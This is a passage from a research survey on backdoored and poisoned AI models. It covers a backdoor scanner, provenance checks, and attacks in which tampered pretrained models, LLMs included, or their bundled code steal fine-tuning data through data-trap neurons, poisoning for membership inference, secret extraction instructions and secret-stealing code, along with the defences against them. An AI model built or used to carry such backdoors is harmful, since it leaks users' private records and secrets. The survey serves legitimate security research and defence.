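Tanveer's own scanner tries to find a backdoor when the user knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's aim. It feeds rare and special tokens to the model, looks for unusual activations, and places promising tokens in ordinary chats. It then checks whether the model's output contains a request for an action, such as running a program, but does not carry out the action. If a clean copy of the model is available, the scanner also compares the weights. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

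In a test of 22 models without clean copies for comparison, the scanner labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A "suspicious" verdict therefore doesn't help a user tell a backdoored model from a clean one, and a site that accepted only "clean" models would have rejected all 22. Tanveer had also adjusted the rules on some of the same models, so the scanner may catch a smaller share of backdoors in new ones. A "backdoored" verdict also requires text that looks like an action, so a model whose backdoor only spreads a falsehood would not receive one.

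Comparing a model with a clean copy revealed more. In one edit of Microsoft's Phi-2, Tanveer had changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, and the model's most likely next token stayed the same throughout eight test prompts. Yet the most altered row of weights had an outlier score of 226. Tanveer then tried to build backdoors that would pass the comparison, but none of the nine completed attempts produced the attacker's text. However, the comparison also flags harmless fine-tuning. In the Llama test, the harmlessly fine-tuned model had an outlier score of 14.1, almost the same as the poisoned model's 14.6.

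Whether removal worked again depended on the model. Deleting the least active 1% of rows left the Phi-2 backdoor working but disabled one in Llama 3.2. Rounding the weights to 8-bit precision stopped the exact output in all three models that had produced it before. But Tanveer only simulated the rounding and didn't check whether the models remained useful.

### Checksums, signatures and base models

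A user can also check where a file came from. Checksums, like the hashes in the Caffe Model Zoo, don't help if the attacker also controls the page that lists them. Digital signatures are harder to fake, but they don't reveal a backdoor planted before the file was signed.

Zeng and colleagues recommend going further, with a signed manifest that lists the model's origin, earlier versions and later fine-tuning. They cite AIBOM, from the OWASP Foundation, and C2PA, a standard for authenticating photographs and other media that now also covers AI models. Signing a manifest does not prove that its contents are true.

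Comparing a model with its declared base model tests part of that statement. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few lists of weights a lot, so the edit would be conspicuous in an otherwise unmodified copy.

| Check | What a match or difference establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file matches the published fingerprint | Whether the publisher is honest; whether the file has a backdoor |
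| Signature | Who signed the file, and that it hasn't changed since | What happened to the weights before signing |
| Signed manifest | What the signer states about the model's history | Whether the statement is true and complete |
| Comparison with the base | Which weights changed, and by how much | Why they changed; whether the base itself has a backdoor |

The last row matters most for poisoned pretraining data. A backdoor from that stage is in the base model and every copy, so subtracting one set of weights from the other cancels it out. Compression can also hide a small edit, because it slightly changes nearly all the weights. The comparison requires the true base model. Tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit can check a model's claimed ancestry from its tokeniser and patterns in its weights, but a model derived from an authentic base can still be harmful.

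### Evidence of real cases

None of these studies documents a confirmed malicious backdoor in the weights of a publicly used model. Zeng and colleagues cite, as a public example of the danger, an edited GPT-J that Mithril Security uploaded as a demonstration. The two poisoned models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face have the word "backdoor" in their names. Düzgün found five malicious repositories there in 2026, but they used Windows malware and doctored chat templates rather than altered weights.

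This absence is weak evidence that public models are clean. The researchers tested their detectors on at most about 100 public models, and when a detector flagged a supposedly clean one, they counted the flag as an error. There would also be no victims to report a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

If a scanner flagged a model, an investigator would still need to find a trigger that reliably changes the model's behaviour, and evidence that somebody planted it, to confirm a backdoor. Models can also learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data.

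## 2024 to 2026: From hijacking outputs to stealing fine-tuning data

In 2024, three groups of researchers showed that whoever supplies a pretrained model may be able to recover some of the data that others use to fine-tune it. People who fine-tune a downloaded model on patient records or customer emails often assume that this data is safe because it never leaves their own computers. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) build on BadNets, the trojaning attack and the handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues. As in those attacks, the victim downloads a tampered model, but here the altered weights make the model record some of the examples it is fine-tuned on.

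| | Backdoor that hijacks outputs | Backdoor that records data |
|---|---|---|
| What activates it | The attacker's trigger in an input | A fine-tuning example that happens to fit |
| When | After deployment, as often as the trigger appears | During fine-tuning, ideally only once |
| What the attacker gains | An output of their choice | A copy of a private example |
| Access needed afterwards | A way to get the trigger into the model's input | The fine-tuned weights or, for simple networks, thousands of queries |

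In Feng and Tramèr's attack, the attacker alters the model once, before the user downloads it, and does not see any of the training that follows. The user adds a new last layer with random weights, then fine-tunes the whole model with ordinary gradient descent.

### How a neuron can record its input

Take a single neuron with the activation

h = ReLU(w · x + b),

where x is the input, w the list of weights and b the bias. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to h. If the neuron is active, raising the bias by a small amount raises h by the same amount, so the slope of the loss with respect to the bias is also g. Raising the weight wᵢ by that amount raises h by xᵢ times as much, so the slope for that weight is g × xᵢ. The gradient for the whole list of weights is therefore g times x, and dividing it by the bias gradient gives back x.

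For example, let x = (0.5, 0.2), g = 4 and the learning rate be 0.1. The weight gradients are 2 and 0.8, so one training step changes the weights by −0.2 and −0.08, and the bias by −0.4. An attacker who knows the original weights and bias can subtract them from the new ones to get these changes, then divide each weight change by the bias change to recover the input exactly: −0.2/−0.4 = 0.5 and −0.08/−0.4 = 0.2.

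Fowl and colleagues used this ratio in 2021 against federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. A malicious server can read each update as it arrives, whereas Feng and Tramèr's attacker sees only the final weights, after thousands of steps. Any later example that activates the neuron corrupts the stored example. If the input (0.1, 0.9) also activates it, with g = 2, the total changes are −0.22 and −0.26 for the weights and −0.6 for the bias. The ratios are then 0.37 and 0.43, which match neither example.

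### Closing the trap

The neuron therefore has to shut off as soon as it has recorded something. Feng and Tramèr call a neuron that does this a data trap. Suppose it captures the example x̂, and η is the learning rate. On any later input x, the neuron's sum before ReLU is

(w · x + b) − ηg(x̂ · x + 1).

The trap stays shut if the sum is never positive again. This is guaranteed under two conditions:

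- x̂ · x + 1 is positive for every later input, which is always true if the input values lie between 0 and 1, as scaled pixels do.
- g is positive, and large enough to outweigh the original sum.

In the example, ηg is 0.4, so the sum falls by at least 0.4 on every later input. An input that previously gave a sum of 0.3 no longer activates the neuron, but one that gave 1.5 still activates it, because the sum can fall by at most 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.68. The attacker therefore needs a much larger g.

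Once the sum is negative on all inputs, plain gradient descent no longer changes the weights, just as it doesn't change those of a guarded neuron in a handcrafted backdoor.

To make g large, the attacker sends the trap's output through a very large weight A on its way to the last layer. The slope is then

g = A Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the last layer's weight from the trap to label i, sᵢ is the probability the model gives that label, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. When the trap fires, its signal drowns out the rest of the network, and nearly all the probability goes to the label with the largest v. Suppose this label has v = 0.3, the correct label has v = −0.1, and A is 500. Then g is about 500 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 200, and the trap closes.

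If the favoured label is correct, there is almost no error to correct, so the slope is close to zero or negative and the trap stays open or opens further. Because the user's last layer starts with random weights, the favoured label is correct with a probability of about 1/C for C classes. The trap therefore closes with a probability of about 1 − 1/C, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. This is the success rate, as the paper's derivation and its estimate of k(1 − 1/C) captured inputs from k traps show, although the paper calls it the failure rate at one point.

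An attacker who publishes a complete classifier can do better if the user keeps its last layer, because each trap can then be connected to a label that the captured example is unlikely to have. In Feng and Tramèr's image tests, no traps became unrecoverable with a last layer built this way.

### A test with 64 traps

To steal several examples, the attacker gives each trap different random weights, so that different inputs activate different traps. The biases must make each trap selective, but not so selective that it never activates. If the user has D examples and trains on B at a time, the share of examples that activate a trap should be above 1/D and far below 1/B.

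Feng and Tramèr tested this on a small fully connected network with 64 traps, which a user trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 64 for 20 epochs. They set p to 0.001, so about ten photographs fitted each trap. When one of these photographs appears in a batch, there is a roughly 6% chance that the same batch contains another that fits the trap. With ten classes, about 58 of the 64 traps should close. Most of the recovered photographs were indistinguishable from the originals. Some traps failed to close and recorded an unusable jumble, while others held a blend of two photographs from the same batch.

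The researchers used the fine-tuning data to set the biases, which a real attacker couldn't do. They chose loose values to imitate an attacker who has only similar data. An attacker can also use a picture as a trap's weights. In the researchers' tests, such traps tended to catch similar pictures, often with much the same background.

### Stealing whole sentences and pictures from transformers

The feed-forward layers of a transformer process each token separately, so simple traps would collect stray words from different sentences. Feng and Tramèr captured whole inputs by rewiring the first attention layer to average all the tokens in an input and attach the average to each one. Each trap fires only if the average matches and the token is in one particular position. A group of traps, one for each position, then records the entire input.

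They built such groups into BERT and into a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts each picture into 49 patches and treats them as tokens, so stealing one picture takes 49 traps. Both models use GELU, a smoother function than ReLU that never shuts a neuron off completely, so a closed trap keeps absorbing traces of later examples. The models also rescale each token's list of numbers in every block, which can weaken the trap's signal. The researchers reduced both problems by using large constants.

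The traps also take up space in the model. The altered ViT kept only eight of its 12 blocks, and 448 of the 768 numbers for each token, for ordinary work. It still yielded recognisable greyscale versions of photographs from Caltech 101, a set of pictures of 101 kinds of object, but test accuracy fell from 95.0% for the original model to 82.6%. Shrinking the model accounted for 3.7 points of the loss, and adding the traps accounted for the rest.

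BERT, fine-tuned on 5,452 short questions in 50 categories, reached a test accuracy of 78%. In one full list of 16 recovered questions, 13 contain a complete training question, some followed by stray words. The other three mix several questions or can't be matched to a single one.

The attack therefore recovers dozens of examples rather than a whole dataset. Feng and Tramèr also report only runs in which the model remained useful, because a trap that stays open can ruin a transformer during training. They kept this risk low by using fewer groups of traps than there were classes. They suggest an attacker could make up for the lost accuracy by starting from a larger model.

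### Adapters and the Adam optimiser

Many users freeze the pretrained weights and train only small added layers called adapters. The most common kind, LoRA, represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. For a table of 768 by 3,072 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 30,720 trainable numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work.

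*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) builds a similar trap into an adapter, for an attacker who runs the server in federated learning. The attack, NeuroImprint, makes each neuron active only when its input sum falls within a narrow range, so that each example should activate just one neuron. This requires an unusual activation function. The other layers can use LoRA, but the recording layer can't, because LoRA's narrow matrices would lose too much of the recorded example.

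The researchers also had to account for Adam, the usual training method for language models, which adjusts each weight's step to the size of its past gradients. The first time a weight changes under Adam, the step size hardly depends on the gradient's size. In the two-number example, both weights and the bias would change by about the same amount, so the ratios would be (1, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.2), preserving only the signs of the original numbers. A token is represented by many numbers, 64 in the BERT version of the attack, so the pattern of signs is probably often enough to identify the word or a similar one.

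In the main tests, the victim had 800 fine-tuning examples and the adapter had 2,000 recording neurons. Shi and colleagues recovered between 53% and 80% of the examples, a slightly wider range than the 59% to 79% in their abstract. With plain gradient descent, the average similarity in meaning between the recovered texts and the originals was at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. With a variant of Adam, the averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.93.

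This attacker, the server, has more control than Feng and Tramèr's. It receives the result after a single round, in which the victim goes through the data only once, so no neuron processes the same example twice. It can also send the other participants a version of the model whose recording neurons almost never fire. The combined update then reveals the victim's data even if a cryptographic protocol hides the individual updates.

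### Stealing data through queries

Reading the traps directly requires the fine-tuned weights, which many companies keep private. Feng and Tramèr showed that, for a simple network, an attacker can recover a captured picture just by sending inputs and looking at the scores. The attacker sets all input values except one to zero and varies that one until the trap opens. The scores then change abruptly because the trap's output passes through a very large weight.

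In the example, suppose the original weights and bias were negligible next to the recorded changes. The trap now has weights of about −0.2 and −0.08 and a bias of −0.4. With the second input value at zero, the trap opens when the first falls below −2, since −0.2 × (−2) − 0.4 = 0. Dividing −1 by this turning point gives the recorded value, 0.5. Repeating the search for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture took fewer than 10,000 queries.

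A closed trap doesn't respond to any ordinary image, so the attacker has to send pixel values outside the valid range. A service that accepts only normal image files would block this version of the attack. Feng and Tramèr demonstrated it on a small network, not on a transformer.

In membership inference, which is easier, the attacker already has a record, such as a person's medical file, and wants to know whether it was in the fine-tuning data. Feng and Tramèr build a neuron that only this record activates. Fine-tuning changes the weights leading out of the neuron only if the record is present. Afterward, the attacker submits the record and checks whether the scores have changed. In the ideal version, this reveals with certainty whether the record was in the data.

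### How close the attack comes to the limit of differential privacy

Differential privacy is the standard way to limit what a model can reveal about any single record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

P(model trained on D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model trained on D′ is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If we ignore the tiny δ, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7 when ε is 1 and almost 3,000 when ε is 8.

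DP-SGD, the most common method for training neural networks with differential privacy, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total at every step. Its privacy proof covers the worst case, in which one example's gradient falls entirely on weights that no other example affects, and the attacker sees the noisy gradient at every step. Some developers considered this so pessimistic that they accepted values of ε above 8, assuming that the real leakage was far lower.

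A backdoored model creates the first half of that worst case. The target record alone activates the chosen neuron, strongly enough that at least 97% of the length of its capped gradient falls on a few weights known to the attacker. The attacker doesn't see the individual steps, but the final weights contain the sum of all the contributions and noise.

Feng and Tramèr used these sums to calculate a lower bound on the leakage. The bound was 64% of the proven limit for ε = 1, and 72% to 73% for ε = 3, 5 and 8, before a small correction for the part of the gradient that falls elsewhere. In these tests, the user froze most of a small image network and trained only the last layer or last few layers.

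Even this close to the limit, the attacker often guesses wrong. At ε = 3, the target record takes part in about 27 training steps and adds 27 units to the attacker's measurement, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 52. If the record is equally likely to be present or absent, the best simple threshold is right about 60% of the time at ε = 3 and about 73% at ε = 8. The bound comes from rare outcomes in which the evidence is much stronger. A user who picked a large ε because the proof seemed overcautious still can't rely on that margin with an untrusted model.

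### Poisoning a model to sharpen membership inference

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors*, poison the pretrained model through further training instead of building traps. Their coauthors include Hong and Carlini, two of the three researchers behind the handcrafted backdoors. The attacker needs only query access to the fine-tuned model, including its scores, but must have the records of interest before poisoning the model.

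Ordinary membership inference relies on models having a lower loss on examples they were trained on. Wen and colleagues widen this gap in advance. For CLIP, a model that links images and text, the attacker minimises

αL_clean − (1 − α)L_target,

where L_clean is the average loss on other data, L_target is the average loss on the records of interest, and α sets the balance. The minus sign makes the model unusually bad at the target records. Fine-tuning then lowers the loss on those in the user's data, while it stays high on the rest.

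For language models, they found that changing the minus sign to a plus worked better. This makes the model memorise all the target records before release. Fine-tuning then reinforces its memory of the records that are in the user's data, and the model tends to forget the others.

The table shows the percentage of fine-tuning records that the attack identified, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of records outside the fine-tuning data.

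| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.6 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 5.9 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet photographs | 18.8 | 50.3 |
| Text with invented personal details | 24.2 | 96.3 |
| Text with personal details from a public privacy dataset | 4.9 | 87.4 |
| Medical notes with invented patients | 2.4 | 93.3 |

The text results partly reflect a favourable set-up, because each personal record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data in the main experiments. The poisoned models would not have looked suspicious, since accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning fell by only 0.2 points and the language models did no worse on ordinary text. Poisoning also exposed similar records that the attacker had not chosen, and the attack identified 66.4% of these in the public privacy dataset. The paper prints this figure as 0.664%, which is a fraction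 with a misplaced percent sign, as are the figures it is compared with.

In *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker no longer needs to know the records in advance, but does need a dataset similar to the user's and a way to obtain the fine-tuned model's loss on chosen texts. The attacker also publishes instructions with the model, such as when to stop training, which many users would follow without suspicion.

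In the simplest version, the attacker trains the model on data similar to the users' fine-tuning data before releasing it. The model has then already learned many of the general patterns, so it starts memorising individual examples sooner during fine-tuning. If users are likely to stop once the model reaches a certain quality, the attacker instead weakens the model before release, so that users train for longer and repeat each example more often.

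Adapters normally leak less about the training data than full fine-tuning does, but PreCurious removes much of this advantage. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 68.3% of the medical abstracts used to fine-tune a tampered small GPT-2 model with one type of adapter, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary model. On Enron emails, the rate rose only from 0.3% to 2.4%. The tampered models also predicted new text better than the ordinary ones in these tests, so users would have had reason to prefer them.

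### Asking a language model for its fine-tuning data

Membership inference can only confirm a guess that a particular text was in the training data. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) recover text the attacker doesn't already know from a deployed chatbot. The attack targets the questions in the fine-tuning data, which are often the most valuable part because another model can easily supply the answers.

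Before release, the attacker trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a question from its training data that begins with a given word. The model initially repeats the attacker's questions, but after a user fine-tunes it, the same instruction makes it repeat the user's questions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model learns a general link between the instruction and whatever questions it has been trained on, and that this link persists when the questions change.

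The attack depends on a setting, used by several popular training programs, that computes the loss on the user's questions as well as on the answers. The model therefore learns to predict the questions and partly memorises them. Computing the loss on the answers alone should remove the main source of this memorisation.

The researchers tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Without knowing the first words of the fine-tuning questions, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. With a complete list of first words, this rose to 94.9%. The attacker tries common first words and collects 2,000 answers for each one that seems to begin a question in the fine-tuning data. Fifty first words covered 88.5% of the questions in one dataset and 96.4% in the other. Trying fifty words can take up to 100,000 queries, which a service might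 notice or limit.

Even a model without the backdoor leaks some of its fine-tuning data. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the secret instruction recovered 9.1% of the questions without the backdoor and 39.6% with it. The backdoored models did as well as the ordinary ones on general tests.

### Theft through the code that comes with a model

All these attacks work badly on passwords, access keys and card numbers, which look random and may appear only once in the data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, overcome this by tampering with the code as well. Many models come with their own program files, which run on the user's computer during fine-tuning. By the researchers' count, nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to let these files run.

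The malicious code scans the training data for patterns that look like secrets and makes the model memorise each one together with a numbered question. Nothing leaves the user's computer at this stage. Once the model is online, the attacker asks it these questions. Each answer includes a check code computed from the secret, which lets the attacker tell whether the model has reproduced the secret correctly or made it up.

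This attack is malware rather than a backdoor in the published weights, but it uses the fine-tuned weights to carry the stolen data out. In the main tests, on a 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA, the attacker recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly, while Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none. The secrets were synthetic and made up 0.37% of the tokens. When that share rose to 0.68%, recovery fell to 66.9%, though the attacker still recovered 84.8% from an 8-billion-parameter model.

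### Defences

The fine-tuning method and what the service reveals can greatly affect how many records an attacker identifies. Wen and colleagues measured this with the public privacy dataset. The figures are again the percentage of records identified at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| What the user does | Ordinary model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes all the weights | 4.9 | 87.4 |
| Fine-tunes with LoRA | 2.0 | 32.6 |
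| Fine-tunes with LoRA on a model stored at 8-bit precision | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Fine-tunes with LoRA on a model stored at 4-bit precision | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Fine-tunes all the weights, then runs the model at 4-bit precision | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tunes all the weights, but reveals only the five highest token probabilities | 2.8 | 44.8 |

Low-precision LoRA nearly cancels the effect of the poisoning, although the models also predict text slightly worse. LoRA should also hinder Feng and Tramèr's data trap, because it freezes the trap's weights and stores changes only in compressed form. But LoRA does not stop every attack. PreCurious raised leakage with LoRA on all three of its datasets, Zhang and colleagues report that their attack withstands LoRA, and the code attack worked at least 90% of the time with LoRA, low-precision LoRA and full fine-tuning.

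Differential privacy is the broadest defence. With ε = 4, it stopped the code attack completely but also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that it reduces leakage but makes the model much less useful. Liu and colleagues report that three email addresses remained exposed even at ε = 0.05, when the attacker also had a copy of the dataset with the personal details removed. At that level, a single record can have almost no influence on the model. The addresses may therefore have appeared in many records, which the guarantee for a single record does not cover, or the attacker may have inferred them partly from the cleaned copy.

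Attempts to detect the backdoor before fine-tuning have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues asked models for their training questions in words that differed from the secret instruction. They recovered 26.7% of the questions from a backdoored model and 4.6% from an ordinary one, a clear warning sign. But when the attacker had used a meaningless phrase as the instruction, the same check recovered only 6.2%, and the backdoor remained effective. Training for more epochs made the leak worse because the model memorised the questions better.

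Recording neurons are easier to spot in the weights. Shi and colleagues note that theirs have identical rows of weights and unusual biases, and that disguising these would make the attack less effective. The data traps in Feng and Tramèr's small network use connecting weights between 500 and 1,000, which should stand out just as clearly. Poisoned models have no such obvious marks, and Wen and colleagues recommend checksums for them as a short-term measure.

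Inspecting the weights may not reveal the code attack, because the published weights can be clean. Four standard code scanners did not detect the malicious code, and neither did any of 30 audits by two AI models. The code could also turn off differential privacy without the user knowing. Li and colleagues therefore advise users not to run a model's own code by default, and to remove passwords and keys from the data before fine-tuning.
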